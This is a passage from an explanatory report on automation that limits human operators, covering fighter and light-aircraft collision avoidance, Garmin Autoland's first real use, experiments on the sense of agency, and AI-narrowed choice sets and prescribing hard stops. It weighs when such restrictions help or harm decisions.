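Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied why test pilots accepted a system that could take control of their aircraft. Trust depended on the system not activating needlessly, on recoveries similar to those a pilot would have flown, and on training that showed the system was reliable. The finding about needless activations supports the designers' decision to give non-interference such a high priority. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed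 operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and found that they generally trusted the system.

Pilots can explain in interviews why they keep the system on, but finding out whether they fly closer to the ground because of it would require comparing flight recordings from before and after the system was introduced.

### Could light aircraft have the same protection?

LeClair and colleagues worked on a version for small propeller aircraft. Their test aircraft, which used a commercial autopilot, made 53 flights totaling 61 hours. The system avoided terrain in recreations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations, but the team found critical deficiencies in the software.

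A certified autopilot in a light aircraft generally commands less than 2 g, so it cannot fly the F-16's recovery. The team found that a system can partly make up for this by evaluating several escape routes, such as turns to either side, instead of only a straight-ahead pull-up. Having more routes available lets the system wait longer before it intervenes.

The proposed design alerts the pilot before it takes over and must have a disconnect that gives the pilot manual control immediately. The proposal distinguishes two kinds of error. A nuisance activation interferes with the flight but leads to no danger if the pilot does nothing. An activation that creates a risk of collision where there was none violates "do no harm", and regulators would have to hold it to a much stricter standard.

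### Autoland takes over the rest of the flight

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds, so it cannot help passengers whose only pilot has had a heart attack. In that situation, Garmin's Emergency Autoland flies the aircraft to a runway and lands it. It first gained approval in 2020 and is now on more than 2,000 aircraft, from single-engine propeller aeroplanes to small jets, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

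The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways the system can activate. A pilot or passenger can press a button. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the system steadies it, checks whether the pilot responds, and takes over if not. It makes the same check after an automatic emergency descent, which begins when the cabin loses pressure.

Autoland then picks an airport by weather, wind, runway length and whether there is a control tower. It broadcasts a distress call, flies a satellite-guided approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. It avoids terrain, known obstacles and significant weather, but it does not detect other aircraft, check for closed runways or follow instructions from controllers. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. It also can't abandon a landing and try again, according to The Air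 Current, an aviation news publication.

These gaps were acceptable because Garmin and the FAA assumed that nobody on board could fly. The usual standard for airliners allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current that this standard would have kept the system out of many small aircraft, and that the chances of a good outcome without a pilot were already "really quite low". Regulators largely agreed and accepted a lower standard.

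The argument depends on who is in the cockpit. Suppose Autoland crashes once in 1,000 uses (an invented figure). If everyone aboard would otherwise have died, it saves them 999 times out of 1,000. But if two healthy pilots would crash in only one of 10,000 such emergencies, leaving Autoland on makes a crash ten times as likely as letting them fly.

### Two conscious pilots over Colorado

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, and suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The emergency descent and then Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

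The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the pilots were not incapacitated, and that both had put on their oxygen masks immediately and chosen to leave the system engaged. A pilot flying nearby provided some independent evidence for this by recording one of the King Air's crew saying that they could communicate only on the emergency frequency. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) carried an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, which would fit a crew who were awake but could not change frequency.

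The operator's full explanation appears in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The aircraft was in cloud and ice over mountains, and the crew did not know why pressurization had failed. Autoland was also "binary (all-or-nothing)". The crew could cancel it and take back full control, or leave it on and monitor it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They could not let it fly while they chose the radio frequency.

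It is unclear why the system took over from two responsive pilots, given the check the FAA describes. The pilots may have missed the prompt while dealing with the emergency, or decided not to answer it.

Opinions differ on whether the pilots should have kept Autoland on. The aircraft's flight manual limits it to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although King Air Magazine describes it as useful in other emergencies too. A pilot in command may break any rule to the extent an emergency requires, and the crew relied on this authority. The manual did not mention that the system could not abandon a landing, which a pilot supervising it would need to know. The safe landing doesn't settle whether the choice was wise, because two capable pilots would probably have landed safely without it too.

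Auto GCAS has an override because a conscious pilot might disagree with it. Autoland also has one, but its designers gave less thought to a conscious pilot who wanted to keep control. They arranged the passengers' touchscreen to keep frightened people's hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button, and protections like this against untrained passengers can hinder a trained pilot.

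### The price of waiting

A late intervention leaves little time to notice that the machine is wrong. If Auto GCAS pulls up unnecessarily, the pilot can cancel the recovery, and the aircraft is at least moving away from the ground. A failure to act is worse, because a pilot who was counting on the system has only the remaining reaction time, perhaps a second or two, to realise this and pull up. A system that is normally silent gives the pilot no sign of the failure, whereas a warning or a gradually stiffening control would have shown earlier that something was happening, or its absence might have raised suspicion.

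Late action also requires an accurate model. In the 45-degree dive described above, a pull that reached only 4.5 g instead of 5 would use about 170 more feet of altitude. A terrain map that is 170 feet too low would have the same effect. Designers can add a margin for these uncertainties, but the system then acts earlier and interrupts more pilots who were in no danger. The motorsport filter faces the same problem, since its learned estimate has to be most accurate near the limit, where ordinary driving provides the least data. Oh and colleagues dealt with this by putting the simulated car into dangerous situations during training, which is easier to do in a simulator than on a road.

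The last moment for a recovery may also come long before the danger looks close. A fighter can usually climb out over the end of a valley. A light aircraft that climbs slowly may run out of room to turn round well before it reaches rising ground, and after that no recovery will work. A system that checks only whether the aircraft can climb may start its recovery after the valley has become too narrow for a turn. A system for slow-climbing aircraft has to predict further ahead and consider more kinds of escape, and its predictions become less accurate with distance.

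Some mistakes never reach a last moment that these systems can detect. A crew may choose a poor route, burn too much fuel or continue into worsening weather, and each step can pass a check that covers only the next few seconds. The racing filter had a similar limitation, because it kept drivers on the track but did not teach them to prepare for a corner. When the assistance ended, average lap times in both assisted groups got worse, while the unassisted drivers kept improving. The differences were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that drivers had come to depend on the filter. Oh and colleagues propose adding a layer that coaches the driver before the filter is needed, using cues that don't act on the controls.

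## What restriction does to the operator's sense of control

Drivers in the racing simulator felt less in control when a filter took over completely than when it made smaller corrections, so an operator's sense of agency depends partly on how a machine intervenes. Many researchers suspect that operators who lose their sense of agency also become less attentive. If so, a restriction could prevent one kind of accident and make others more likely.

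### Asking people and timing them

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt the same in each. People may also play down their control over a bad outcome to avoid blame.

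Researchers therefore often add an indirect measure called intentional binding, which Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras reported in 2002. When people press a key and cause a tone, the press seems slightly later than it was and the tone slightly earlier, so the interval seems shorter. After an involuntary movement, the interval seems longer than it was, according to *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014). Researchers usually interpret stronger binding as a stronger sense of agency.

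In the clock method, the participant watches a hand go round a dial and reports its position at the moment of the press or the tone. Let *a* be the error in timing the press and *t* the error in timing the tone, with late judgments positive. The subscript 0 marks trials with only a press or only a tone, and 1 marks trials in which the press causes the tone. Then

binding = (a₁ − a₀) + (t₀ − t₁)

If the press seems 20 milliseconds later than it does alone, and the tone 30 ms earlier, the binding is 50 ms.

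In the other method, people estimate the interval directly. This suits realistic tasks better, but it can't show which event seemed to move. Both methods need many trials because single judgments are noisy, so neither could show what a pilot felt during one pull on the stick.

### Four levels of help in an aircraft task

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both ratings and time estimates in an aircraft task. The 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA but had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft.

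Each participant watched an aircraft follow its route on a screen. When another aircraft appeared in its path, the system marked it with a red circle. Avoiding it took three steps, which the participant and the machine shared differently at each level of automation:

| Level | Choose a new heading | Set it with a scroll wheel | Press a button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Participant | Participant |
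| 2 | Machine | Participant | Participant |
| 3 | Machine | Machine | Participant |
| 4 | Machine | Machine | Machine |

A green light and a sound confirmed the engagement. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and the participant estimated the delay. Participants did nine trials at each level, three with each delay. They then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

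With each step up in automation, the time estimates got longer and the ratings fell. At the shortest delay, however, the level of automation did not significantly affect the estimates. This is hard to reconcile with earlier experiments, which had mostly found binding at delays even shorter than 750 ms. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a time window that depends on the task. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

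The first three levels are the easiest to compare because participants pressed the same button and received the same message in each, so something about the earlier steps must have changed their time estimates. Those steps may have affected the sense of agency, but participants who had just chosen and set a heading were also busier, and busy people tend to underestimate how much time has passed. At the fourth level, participants pressed nothing and timed the delay from the light and sound instead, so they were judging a different kind of interval.

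Within each person, the time estimates and the ratings had an average correlation of −0.84. This gives only limited support for binding as a measure of agency, because each correlation rests on just four points. Almost any two quantities that change steadily over four levels, including workload, will correlate strongly.

The automation in this experiment took over the work of choosing, setting and engaging a heading, but any command that the participant engaged took effect. In the earlier notation, the automation supplied some or all of the command *u*, whereas a hard limit accepts the pilot's *u* and delivers a different *v*. The pilots at Bilbao made all the decisions and control inputs themselves. The experiment shows that people accurately feel they caused a manoeuvre less when they contributed less to it, but it does not show how pilots feel when they pull back and the nose does not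 come up.

### Fewer options and wrong outcomes

Other experiments come closer to restriction by varying the number of available actions. In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (Barlas and Obhi, 2013), 23 students pressed a key while watching a clock. They could use one key, any of three, or any of seven, and every key produced the same tone 200 ms later. Applying the formula above to the reported averages gives binding of 12 ms with one key, 30 ms with three and 67 ms with seven.

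Only the difference between seven keys and one was statistically significant, and only in a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. The difference would have narrowly missed significance in a two-tailed test. People also timed the press almost identically with one key or seven when a tone followed, but when no tone followed, they judged it to be about 22 ms earlier with seven keys than with one. This baseline difference accounts for roughly two-fifths of the extra binding, even though those trials had no outcome to control.

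Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, varied how many options participants had and whether the result matched their action. The 22 participants pressed one of up to four arrow keys, and an arrow then appeared on the screen. It pointed the same way as the key half the time, at random.

| Change | Estimated interval | Rating of control (1 to 6) |
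|---|---|---|
| From one option to four | 432 to 407 ms | 3.32 to 3.87 |
| From a wrong arrow to a matching one | 421 to 413 ms | 2.80 to 4.40 |

Having more options shortened the time estimates three times as much as a matching outcome did, but a matching outcome raised the ratings almost three times as much as having more options did. An experimenter's conclusion about what matters most to people could therefore depend on which measure they used.

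A wrong arrow resembles a cap or a replacement because in each case the person commands one thing and gets another. Based on the ratings, a machine that changes a command should reduce the operator's sense of control more than one that removes options beforehand. But the wrong arrows were random and helped nobody, whereas a protection changes a command to prevent an accident, and a pilot who understands that may feel differently.

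### Acting under orders

*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) examined what happens when someone else makes the choice. Female students worked in pairs and took turns as "agent" and "victim". In one group, the agent could press a key to take five pence from the victim. In another, she could earn five pence by giving the victim a painful electric shock. A second key did neither. Sometimes the agent chose freely, and at other times an experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do on every trial.

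A tone followed each key press, and agents estimated the delay between the two at 370 ms on average when they chose freely and 437 ms under orders. Their estimates under orders did not differ significantly from their estimates when the experimenter pushed their finger down on the key. The free trials always came before the ordered ones in this experiment, so fatigue or practice may have contributed to the difference between free and ordered estimates. In a second experiment with 20 students, agents rated their responsibility at 87% when they chose and 35% under orders. Their brains' electrical response to the tone was also weaker under orders.

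Later experiments found smaller effects on time estimates. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (2021), Caspar, Beyer and colleagues repeated the shock experiment with 25 agents in a brain scanner and the experimenter in another room. Orders did not change these agents' binding on average, but reduced it by 16 ms among 25 people tested outside the scanner. The agents in the scanner still rated their responsibility almost two-thirds lower under orders. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* (2023) reports no significant overall difference in time estimates between free and coerced choices among 27 people.

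Professional training may also matter. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) found that orders affected the time estimates of junior cadets and civilian students differently. Airline pilots train for years to work within procedures and limits, so experiments on students may not predict how pilots react.

People under orders don't make the decision, but they can still disobey by pressing the other key, as agents in the 2021 scanner experiment did on an average of 1.4 trials out of 48. A pilot at a hard limit still decides what to do, but the aircraft prevents it. The pilot may therefore feel fully responsible for a command that the aircraft didn't carry out. None of the coercion experiments tested this situation.

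### Does binding need an intention?

Much of this evidence depends on whether binding measures agency, which is disputed. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to separate a person's intention from everything else that normally accompanies a key press. Participants pressed a virtual button with their own hand, watched a virtual hand press it while their real hand stayed still, or saw the button go down by itself. A tone followed, and they estimated the delay.

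Binding was equally strong whether participants moved or only watched the hand, and weaker when the button moved alone. In NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), the study's co-author Anil Seth writes that people in a follow-up experiment reported more agency when they really moved. If people feel different amounts of agency but show the same binding, binding can't measure agency alone. Suzuki and colleagues argue that the brain perceives any two events as closer together in time if it takes them to be cause and effect.

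Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to replicate the result in three experiments with 26 people each. The actual delays were 200, 400 and 800 ms, an average of 467 ms. People estimated them as follows:

| Experiment | Own hand presses | Virtual hand presses | Button moves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| 2 | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| 3 | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

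In all three experiments, the interval seemed shortest when people moved their own hand, contrary to the 2019 result. The third experiment followed the original procedure closely and replayed each participant's own recorded hand movements. Wiesing and Zimmermann had expected people's tendency to drift towards an average answer to explain the 2019 result, but their data did not support this. They now suspect the original hand-tracking equipment, which they did not test.

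Their results don't settle the dispute. *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) compared voluntary movements with passive ones and with external events. People gave shorter estimates for both kinds of movement than for external events, but no shorter for voluntary movements than for passive ones. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* (2020) supports a position in between. From age six upwards, people judged intervals as shorter when an experimenter's action caused the outcome, and shorter still when their own action did.

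The middle position seems the most plausible, since it explains why binding often appears without intention and why a person's own action often strengthens it. If it is right, binding is a poor measure of small changes in felt control. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study in which results from the clock method and direct estimates were uncorrelated, so the two methods may not measure the same thing. The ratings in these experiments are open to bias, but they are at least answers to questions about control.

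A purely causal account does not easily explain the results from the first three levels of Berberian's task, where the estimates changed even though the button and its effect stayed the same. Differences in mental effort could have changed the estimates without affecting how much control participants felt.

### When blocking a command increases felt control

People can feel more in control when a machine rejects some of their commands. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes an experiment by Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) in which people moved a dot towards a target. With assistance on, the computer carried out only the correct commands. When a delay in the dot's response made the task very difficult, people reported feeling more in control with this assistance than when the computer carried out every command.

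This result is the most relevant to envelope protection because the computer withheld authority from the user. A likely explanation is that people judge control partly by whether they achieve their goal. Wen and colleagues distinguish two comparisons a driver might make, one between the expected and actual movement and the other between the intended and actual outcome. Assistance can make the first match worse and the second better, and people often feel strongly in control if they reach the goal.

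Felt control seems to rise with performance only up to a point. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) reports that Ueda and colleagues (2021) found that the two rose together at low and medium levels of automation. Above 90% automation, felt control fell although performance kept improving, perhaps because people could no longer credit themselves with the success.

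The dot game also differs from the landings at Bilbao and St Simons Island in that its computer could identify the wrong commands, so blocking them always served the player's goal. At Bilbao, the protection left the pilots with neither the movement nor the outcome they wanted. When the same protection prevents a stall, the pilot gets an unexpected movement but a good outcome, and could reasonably feel helped if they notice the intervention.

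Vantrepotte and colleagues tested what happens when the assistance is sometimes wrong. The 34 people in their analysis watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. They chose the direction on half the trials, and on the other half they had to press the key the system selected. The system was less accurate than the participants in some blocks, about as accurate in others and more accurate in the rest. It displayed its confidence in half the trials. A sound followed each press, and participants estimated the delay.

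People underestimated the delay by 159 ms with the least reliable system and 127 ms with the most reliable one. This difference appeared only when the system displayed its confidence. Taking away the choice did not weaken binding. People underestimated the delay by 151 ms when the system chose and 137 ms when they chose themselves, a difference that just missed statistical significance and was in the opposite direction to the one in the coercion experiments.

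If binding measures felt control, people felt most in control when an unreliable system was helping them. The researchers think binding in this task reflected effort instead, since people have to pay more attention to a system that makes mistakes. They did not ask participants to rate their control, so the experiment can't separate felt control from effort. Participants clearly preferred the reliable system, rating its usefulness at 67 out of 100, against 45 for the least reliable one.

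*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) reports a rare case of direct blocking. A brain–machine interface detected one participant's intention to move, and electrical stimulation of the muscles then produced the movement. In some trials the researchers disabled the stimulation, so no movement followed the intention, although a tone still sounded. The participant judged the intention to have come about 200 ms earlier in these trials than in trials where the movement occurred. This shift in perceived timing does not show that the participant felt less in control. None of these experiments tested professional pilots with a machine that blocked their commands.

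### Does felt control affect performance?

Operators who supervise automation are often slow to notice failures and to take over, a difficulty that human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that a weaker sense of agency may be part of the cause:

1. The automation takes over actions or decisions, and the operator feels less in control.
2. The operator pays less attention to events that seem to be outside their control, remembers them less well and monitors errors less closely.
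3. The operator also feels less responsible for the outcome and puts less effort into the task.
4. When the automation fails, the operator notices late and has trouble taking over.

People may also switch off a system that seems to take control away from them, just as pilots switch off one that activates needlessly.

Some evidence supports the individual steps. Experiments have linked a reduced sense of agency to weaker brain responses to errors and poorer memory for events. Drivers using cruise control brake more slowly in an emergency than drivers who control their own speed. In another experiment that both reviews cite, reminders from the car kept drivers holding the wheel and watching the road, but they still failed to stop the car from hitting an obstacle.

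These driving results show that drivers disengaged, but not that a reduced sense of agency caused it. A driver using cruise control has less to do, may have moved a foot away from the pedals, and may trust the car too much. Any of these could slow braking even if the driver's sense of control had no effect. Berberian and colleagues left it to future research to test whether a stronger sense of agency improves performance.

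According to Vantrepotte and colleagues, Le Goff and colleagues came closer to testing this by having an automated system tell its operators what it was about to do, which increased felt control, performance and acceptance. But the messages also gave operators useful information, which could have improved performance directly. In Vantrepotte's experiment, binding was strongest with the least reliable system, but when people chose for themselves, they were right 78% of the time with that system and 83% with the most reliable one. Better advice probably explains the difference in accuracy, but stronger binding does not guarantee better performance.

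A convincing test would vary how much control operators feel they have while keeping the machine's behaviour and the information it provides the same, and then measure how quickly they notice a failure. The Delft sidestick study came close, since pilots clearly preferred having the cues in the stick but flew no better with them. However, it did not measure the sense of agency, and the cues also gave pilots extra information.

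The argument, like the evidence on pilots' skills, fits autopilots better than envelope protection. A few seconds of lost control at a hard limit seems unlikely to cause the gradual loss of vigilance that hours of supervision can. Knowing that the limit exists might still make pilots less careful, but that would be an effect of trust in the protection, which a pilot can have while feeling fully in control.

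Feeling too much in control can be dangerous near a limit. Pagliari and colleagues note that illusions of control are common when people work with machines and might help keep operators engaged, although deliberately creating them raises ethical questions. The A321 captain near Paris and the Praetor crews did not notice that a protection was limiting them. They may have felt entirely in control, which would have left them little reason to stop pulling.

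## When fewer options lead to better decisions

Restricting an operator's options can improve their decisions, regardless of how it affects their sense of control. It can't improve the decisions of someone who always picks the best available option, because every option in the smaller set is also in the larger one. For example, a doctor who never made mistakes would gain nothing from a computer that hid some of the drugs, and would sometimes be unable to prescribe the one a patient needed.

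People make mistakes, and extra options give them more ways to do so. Suppose three options are worth 10, 8 and 0, and a person picks them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The average result is 7.6. If a machine removes the worthless option, and the person still chooses between the other two in the same proportion, the average rises to 9.5. But if the machine removes the best option by mistake, the average falls to 4. A restriction therefore helps if the machine's mistakes about what to remove do less harm than the person's mistakes about what to choose.

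### Comparing the expected losses

The same reasoning applies to a pilot at the edge of the flight envelope. The figures here are invented for illustration.

Suppose that pilots give 10 commands beyond a limit in every million flights. Let *q* now be the share of these commands that are mistakes; the rest are necessary. Allowing a mistaken command results in the loss of 0.5 aircraft on average, as does blocking a necessary one. There are also two false activations per million flights, each resulting in the loss of 0.1 aircraft on average if the pilot can't override it.

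If *q* is 0.9, the pilots make nine mistakes and give one necessary command:

- With no limit, the nine mistakes cost 4.5 aircraft.
- With a hard limit, the blocked necessary command costs 0.5 and the false activations cost 0.2, a total of 0.7.
- A soft limit stops, let's say, 70% of mistakes, and pilots push through it in 80% of the cases where they are right to. The remaining mistakes cost 1.35, the necessary commands that pilots abandon cost 0.1, and the false activations cost 0.04. The total is 1.49.

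The best choice changes with *q*:

| Share of mistakes (*q*) | No limit | Hard limit | Soft limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 0.25 | 1.54 |
| 0.9 | 4.50 | 0.70 | 1.49 |
| 0.7 | 3.50 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 4.20 | 1.14 |

With these figures, the hard limit is best when *q* is above about 0.76, the soft limit is best between about 0.23 and 0.76, and having no limit is best below that. The soft limit's cost hardly changes from the top of the table to the bottom, while the hard limit's cost rises almost seventeenfold. A designer who doesn't know *q* therefore risks much less with a soft limit.

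This result depends on pilots giving way to the soft limit more often when they are wrong than when they are right. If they overrode it 80% of the time in both cases, it would not be the best choice for any value of *q*, because it would be a random mixture of a hard limit and no limit.

Hard and soft limits differ only when the operator insists, so the earlier inequality for blocking attempts applies here to overrides alone. If *A* is the share of overrides that are right, and *B* and *M* are again the harms of a blocked necessary command and a missed mistake, then, leaving false activations aside, it is worth allowing an override when

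A × B > (1 − A) × M

When the two harms are equal, this means more than half of the overrides have to be right. In the example with *q* at 0.9, only 23% are, so the hard limit does better.

### Choosing from a shorter list

Researchers can't risk airliner crashes to measure *A*, but they can measure it easily when the decision is harmless. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked 2,751 people recruited online to identify what was in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 possible answers such as bear, truck and chair. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, and an image classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

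Instead of showing people the classifier's best guess, the researchers used the classifier to shorten the list of answers. They did this with a method called conformal prediction:

1. The classifier gives each of the 16 answers a score between 0 and 1.
2. The researchers run it on 120 photographs whose correct answers they know, and record the score of the correct answer each time.
3. They choose an error rate, α, and find the cutoff that the correct answer reaches in about 1 − α of those photographs.
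4. For a new photograph, the list contains every answer that scores at least as high as the cutoff.

If α is 0.05, about 95% of the lists contain the correct answer. A clear photograph may produce a list with a single answer, while a badly distorted photograph may produce a much longer list. Raising α shortens the lists, but more of them omit the correct answer.

In the strict version of the system, people had to choose from the list, so they were always wrong when it omitted the correct answer. Their overall accuracy was therefore 1 − α times their accuracy on the lists that contained it. With α at 0.05, they had to be right on more than 80% of those lists to beat the 76.0% they achieved alone. Shorter lists make this easier because, except on the easiest photographs, people were more accurate when choosing from a shorter list that included the correct answer.

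The lenient version added an "Other" option, a kind of soft limit that let people choose an answer that was not on the list. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive value of α, even though the lenient version gave them a way out when the list was wrong.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by comparing two counts from the lenient version. People found the correct answer outside the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the correct one was on the list. But the second count seems to include people who chose a wrong answer from the list, which they could also have done in the strict version. The comparison therefore doesn't quite isolate the harm done by letting people choose outside the list, and the direct comparison between the two versions is better evidence.

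In a footnote, the researchers compare their system to the automation that prevents pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is loose. The participants, whom the researchers call experts, were ordinary people doing an online task. They were also less accurate than the classifier and worked from the same photograph, so they usually had no special reason to think they knew better, unlike a pilot who can see a ridge ahead.

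Average accuracy can also hide the people a restriction harms. A restriction that raises accuracy from 76% to 85% might have corrected 9% of the answers and made none wrong, or corrected 19% and made 10% wrong. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) give designers a way to limit how often a person who would have succeeded alone fails because of the system. The designers choose the limit. Using data from two studies with human participants, they found that designers who want fewer of these harms have to accept lower average accuracy.

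Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on who suffers the errors. In labelling photographs, only the total number of errors matters. In a hospital, a restriction can save one patient and harm another, whose doctor might have decided correctly without it.

### Fighting a wildfire with a limited action set

Identifying a photograph takes one decision, but operators usually make a series of decisions, each changing the situation for the next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used a game to study such decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. Their 1,600 participants, also recruited online, played 16,000 rounds in total.

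The player sees a forest of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step, the player chooses one burning tile to put out. The other fires may then spread to neighbouring tiles, more easily where there are more trees. A fire the player leaves alone burns out after three steps. The round ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

An AI system, which the researchers had trained to play the same game, gives every burning tile a score for how good a choice it would be. The scores are then rescaled so that the best tile has 1 and the worst 0. The player may choose the best tile or any other whose score *s* satisfies

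s + W ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε sets how much choice the player has, and *W* is a small random boost, usually below 0.02. The game fades the other burning tiles, and the player can't select them.

Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.88 and 0, and ε is 0.1. The first two tiles are always in the action set, and the fourth never is. The third is included only if the boost is at least 0.02, which happens about one time in 20. With ε at 1, the player can choose any burning tile, and with ε at 0, the AI makes nearly every decision.

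### Finding how much choice to leave

The best value of ε depends on how people play, so the researchers had to find it by experiment. The random boost helps by making the effects of changing ε gradual, so the average result at one value also gives some information about nearby values. Without the boost, a tiny change in ε could suddenly add or remove a tile in many situations.

The researchers designed a search that uses this fact:

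1. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and tests the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75, in four games.
2. It drops a half if its average result is too far below the best one. In the first round, with the settings used in the study, this means more than 38.5 tiles.
3. It divides whatever remains in half again and repeats the test with 16 games per midpoint and a margin half as wide.
4. It continues in this way, with more games and narrower margins, until it has used up its budget of games.

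The search uses few games on poor values and many on promising ones. The researchers tested it on games people had already played at dozens of values of ε. It found good values with fewer games than a method that divided its games evenly across the range. But in the run they describe in detail, the search was allowed 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people had played. A game company could run that many trials, but nobody could tune an airliner's limits this way outside a simulator.

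### How much did the players add?

Players performed best when ε was between about 0.08 and 0.12. At the best value, they did 29.65% better than players without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The researchers measured performance mainly by the number of tiles that caught fire, so these percentages correspond roughly to the reduction in forest lost.

Based on the two percentages, if unaided players lost 50 tiles in an average round, the AI alone would lose about 36.0 and players with the restricted choice about 35.2. Most of the improvement came from the AI, and the players' own judgment saved less than one extra tile. Even that small gain is notable, since the AI was much better than they were. The players chose among options that the AI rated almost equally, where its ranking was probably least reliable and a wrong choice did little harm.

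The 2.31% may be slightly too high, because the researchers tested many values of ε and reported the best result, which is likely to be partly due to chance. When they pooled the games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, the advantage over the AI was still statistically significant (p = 0.01), but they had also chosen that range after seeing the results.

Straitouri and colleagues say that a person using their method does at least as well, on average, as the person or the AI would alone. This follows from the design, because ε = 1 gives the person full choice and ε = 0 leaves almost none, so the best value in between can't be much worse than either end. But the guarantee holds only on average, and only in the conditions where the designers found the best value. A player could still do worse than they would alone in a round where the AI badly misjudged the fire.

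The researchers acknowledge that a toy game may not represent real decisions. The result also may not carry over to pilots or doctors, because the players were not professionals and the AI had all the information about the fire that they had. In the study, a strict restriction beat full freedom, but the researchers did not test a restriction that players could override. They also used one value of ε in every situation. They suggest varying it, which would let a designer leave more choice where the AI is less reliable.

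### A hospital blocks a dangerous pair of drugs

Hospitals have tested restrictions on trained professionals whose decisions had real consequences. The best-known trial concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's medical centre. A hard limit should therefore be more likely to work for this combination than for most other prescribing decisions.

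Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups. In one group, the ordering software blocked any order that combined the two drugs. The clinician could lift the block only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both. The researchers called this block a "nearly hard stop". The other group kept the existing practice, in which a pharmacist contacted the clinician about the order.

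Between August 2006 and February 2007, the clinicians placed 8,826 orders for either drug, and 342 of these triggered an alert. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of the 194 alerts in the blocked group (57.2%) and 20 of the 148 in the other group (13.5%).

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the blocked group had gone without a drug they needed. Two received the antibiotic late, and two received warfarin late. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm. PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that the hospitals abandoned the block.

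The same ethics board had at first refused the trial for the opposite reason. It thought the block would so obviously work that leaving it out for half the clinicians would be unethical.

### Did the block do more good than harm?

The trial can't settle this because it counted orders rather than bleeds. At the other group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded anyway, so the block changed the outcome of roughly 85 orders and delayed four treatments, or about 21 changed orders per delay. The block did more good than harm if a delay was less than 21 times as likely to cause serious harm as a prescription for both drugs. Four delays are too few to give a precise rate, and the true share of alerts that led to a delay could plausibly have been from about 0.6% to 5%.

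The measure of success was also flawed. It counted a block as successful if the clinician gave up the order for at least ten minutes, even if the patient needed it. Some of the 57.2% may therefore have been orders that the block should not have stopped.

Most clinicians who met the block accepted it, but Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs there. Prescribing both is sometimes justified, for instance in patients with HIV, and the inconvenient certification was meant to let such cases through. The block stopped many more mistakes than the pharmacist's call did, but it also led clinicians to abandon some necessary orders.

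### Stronger blocks, weaker evidence

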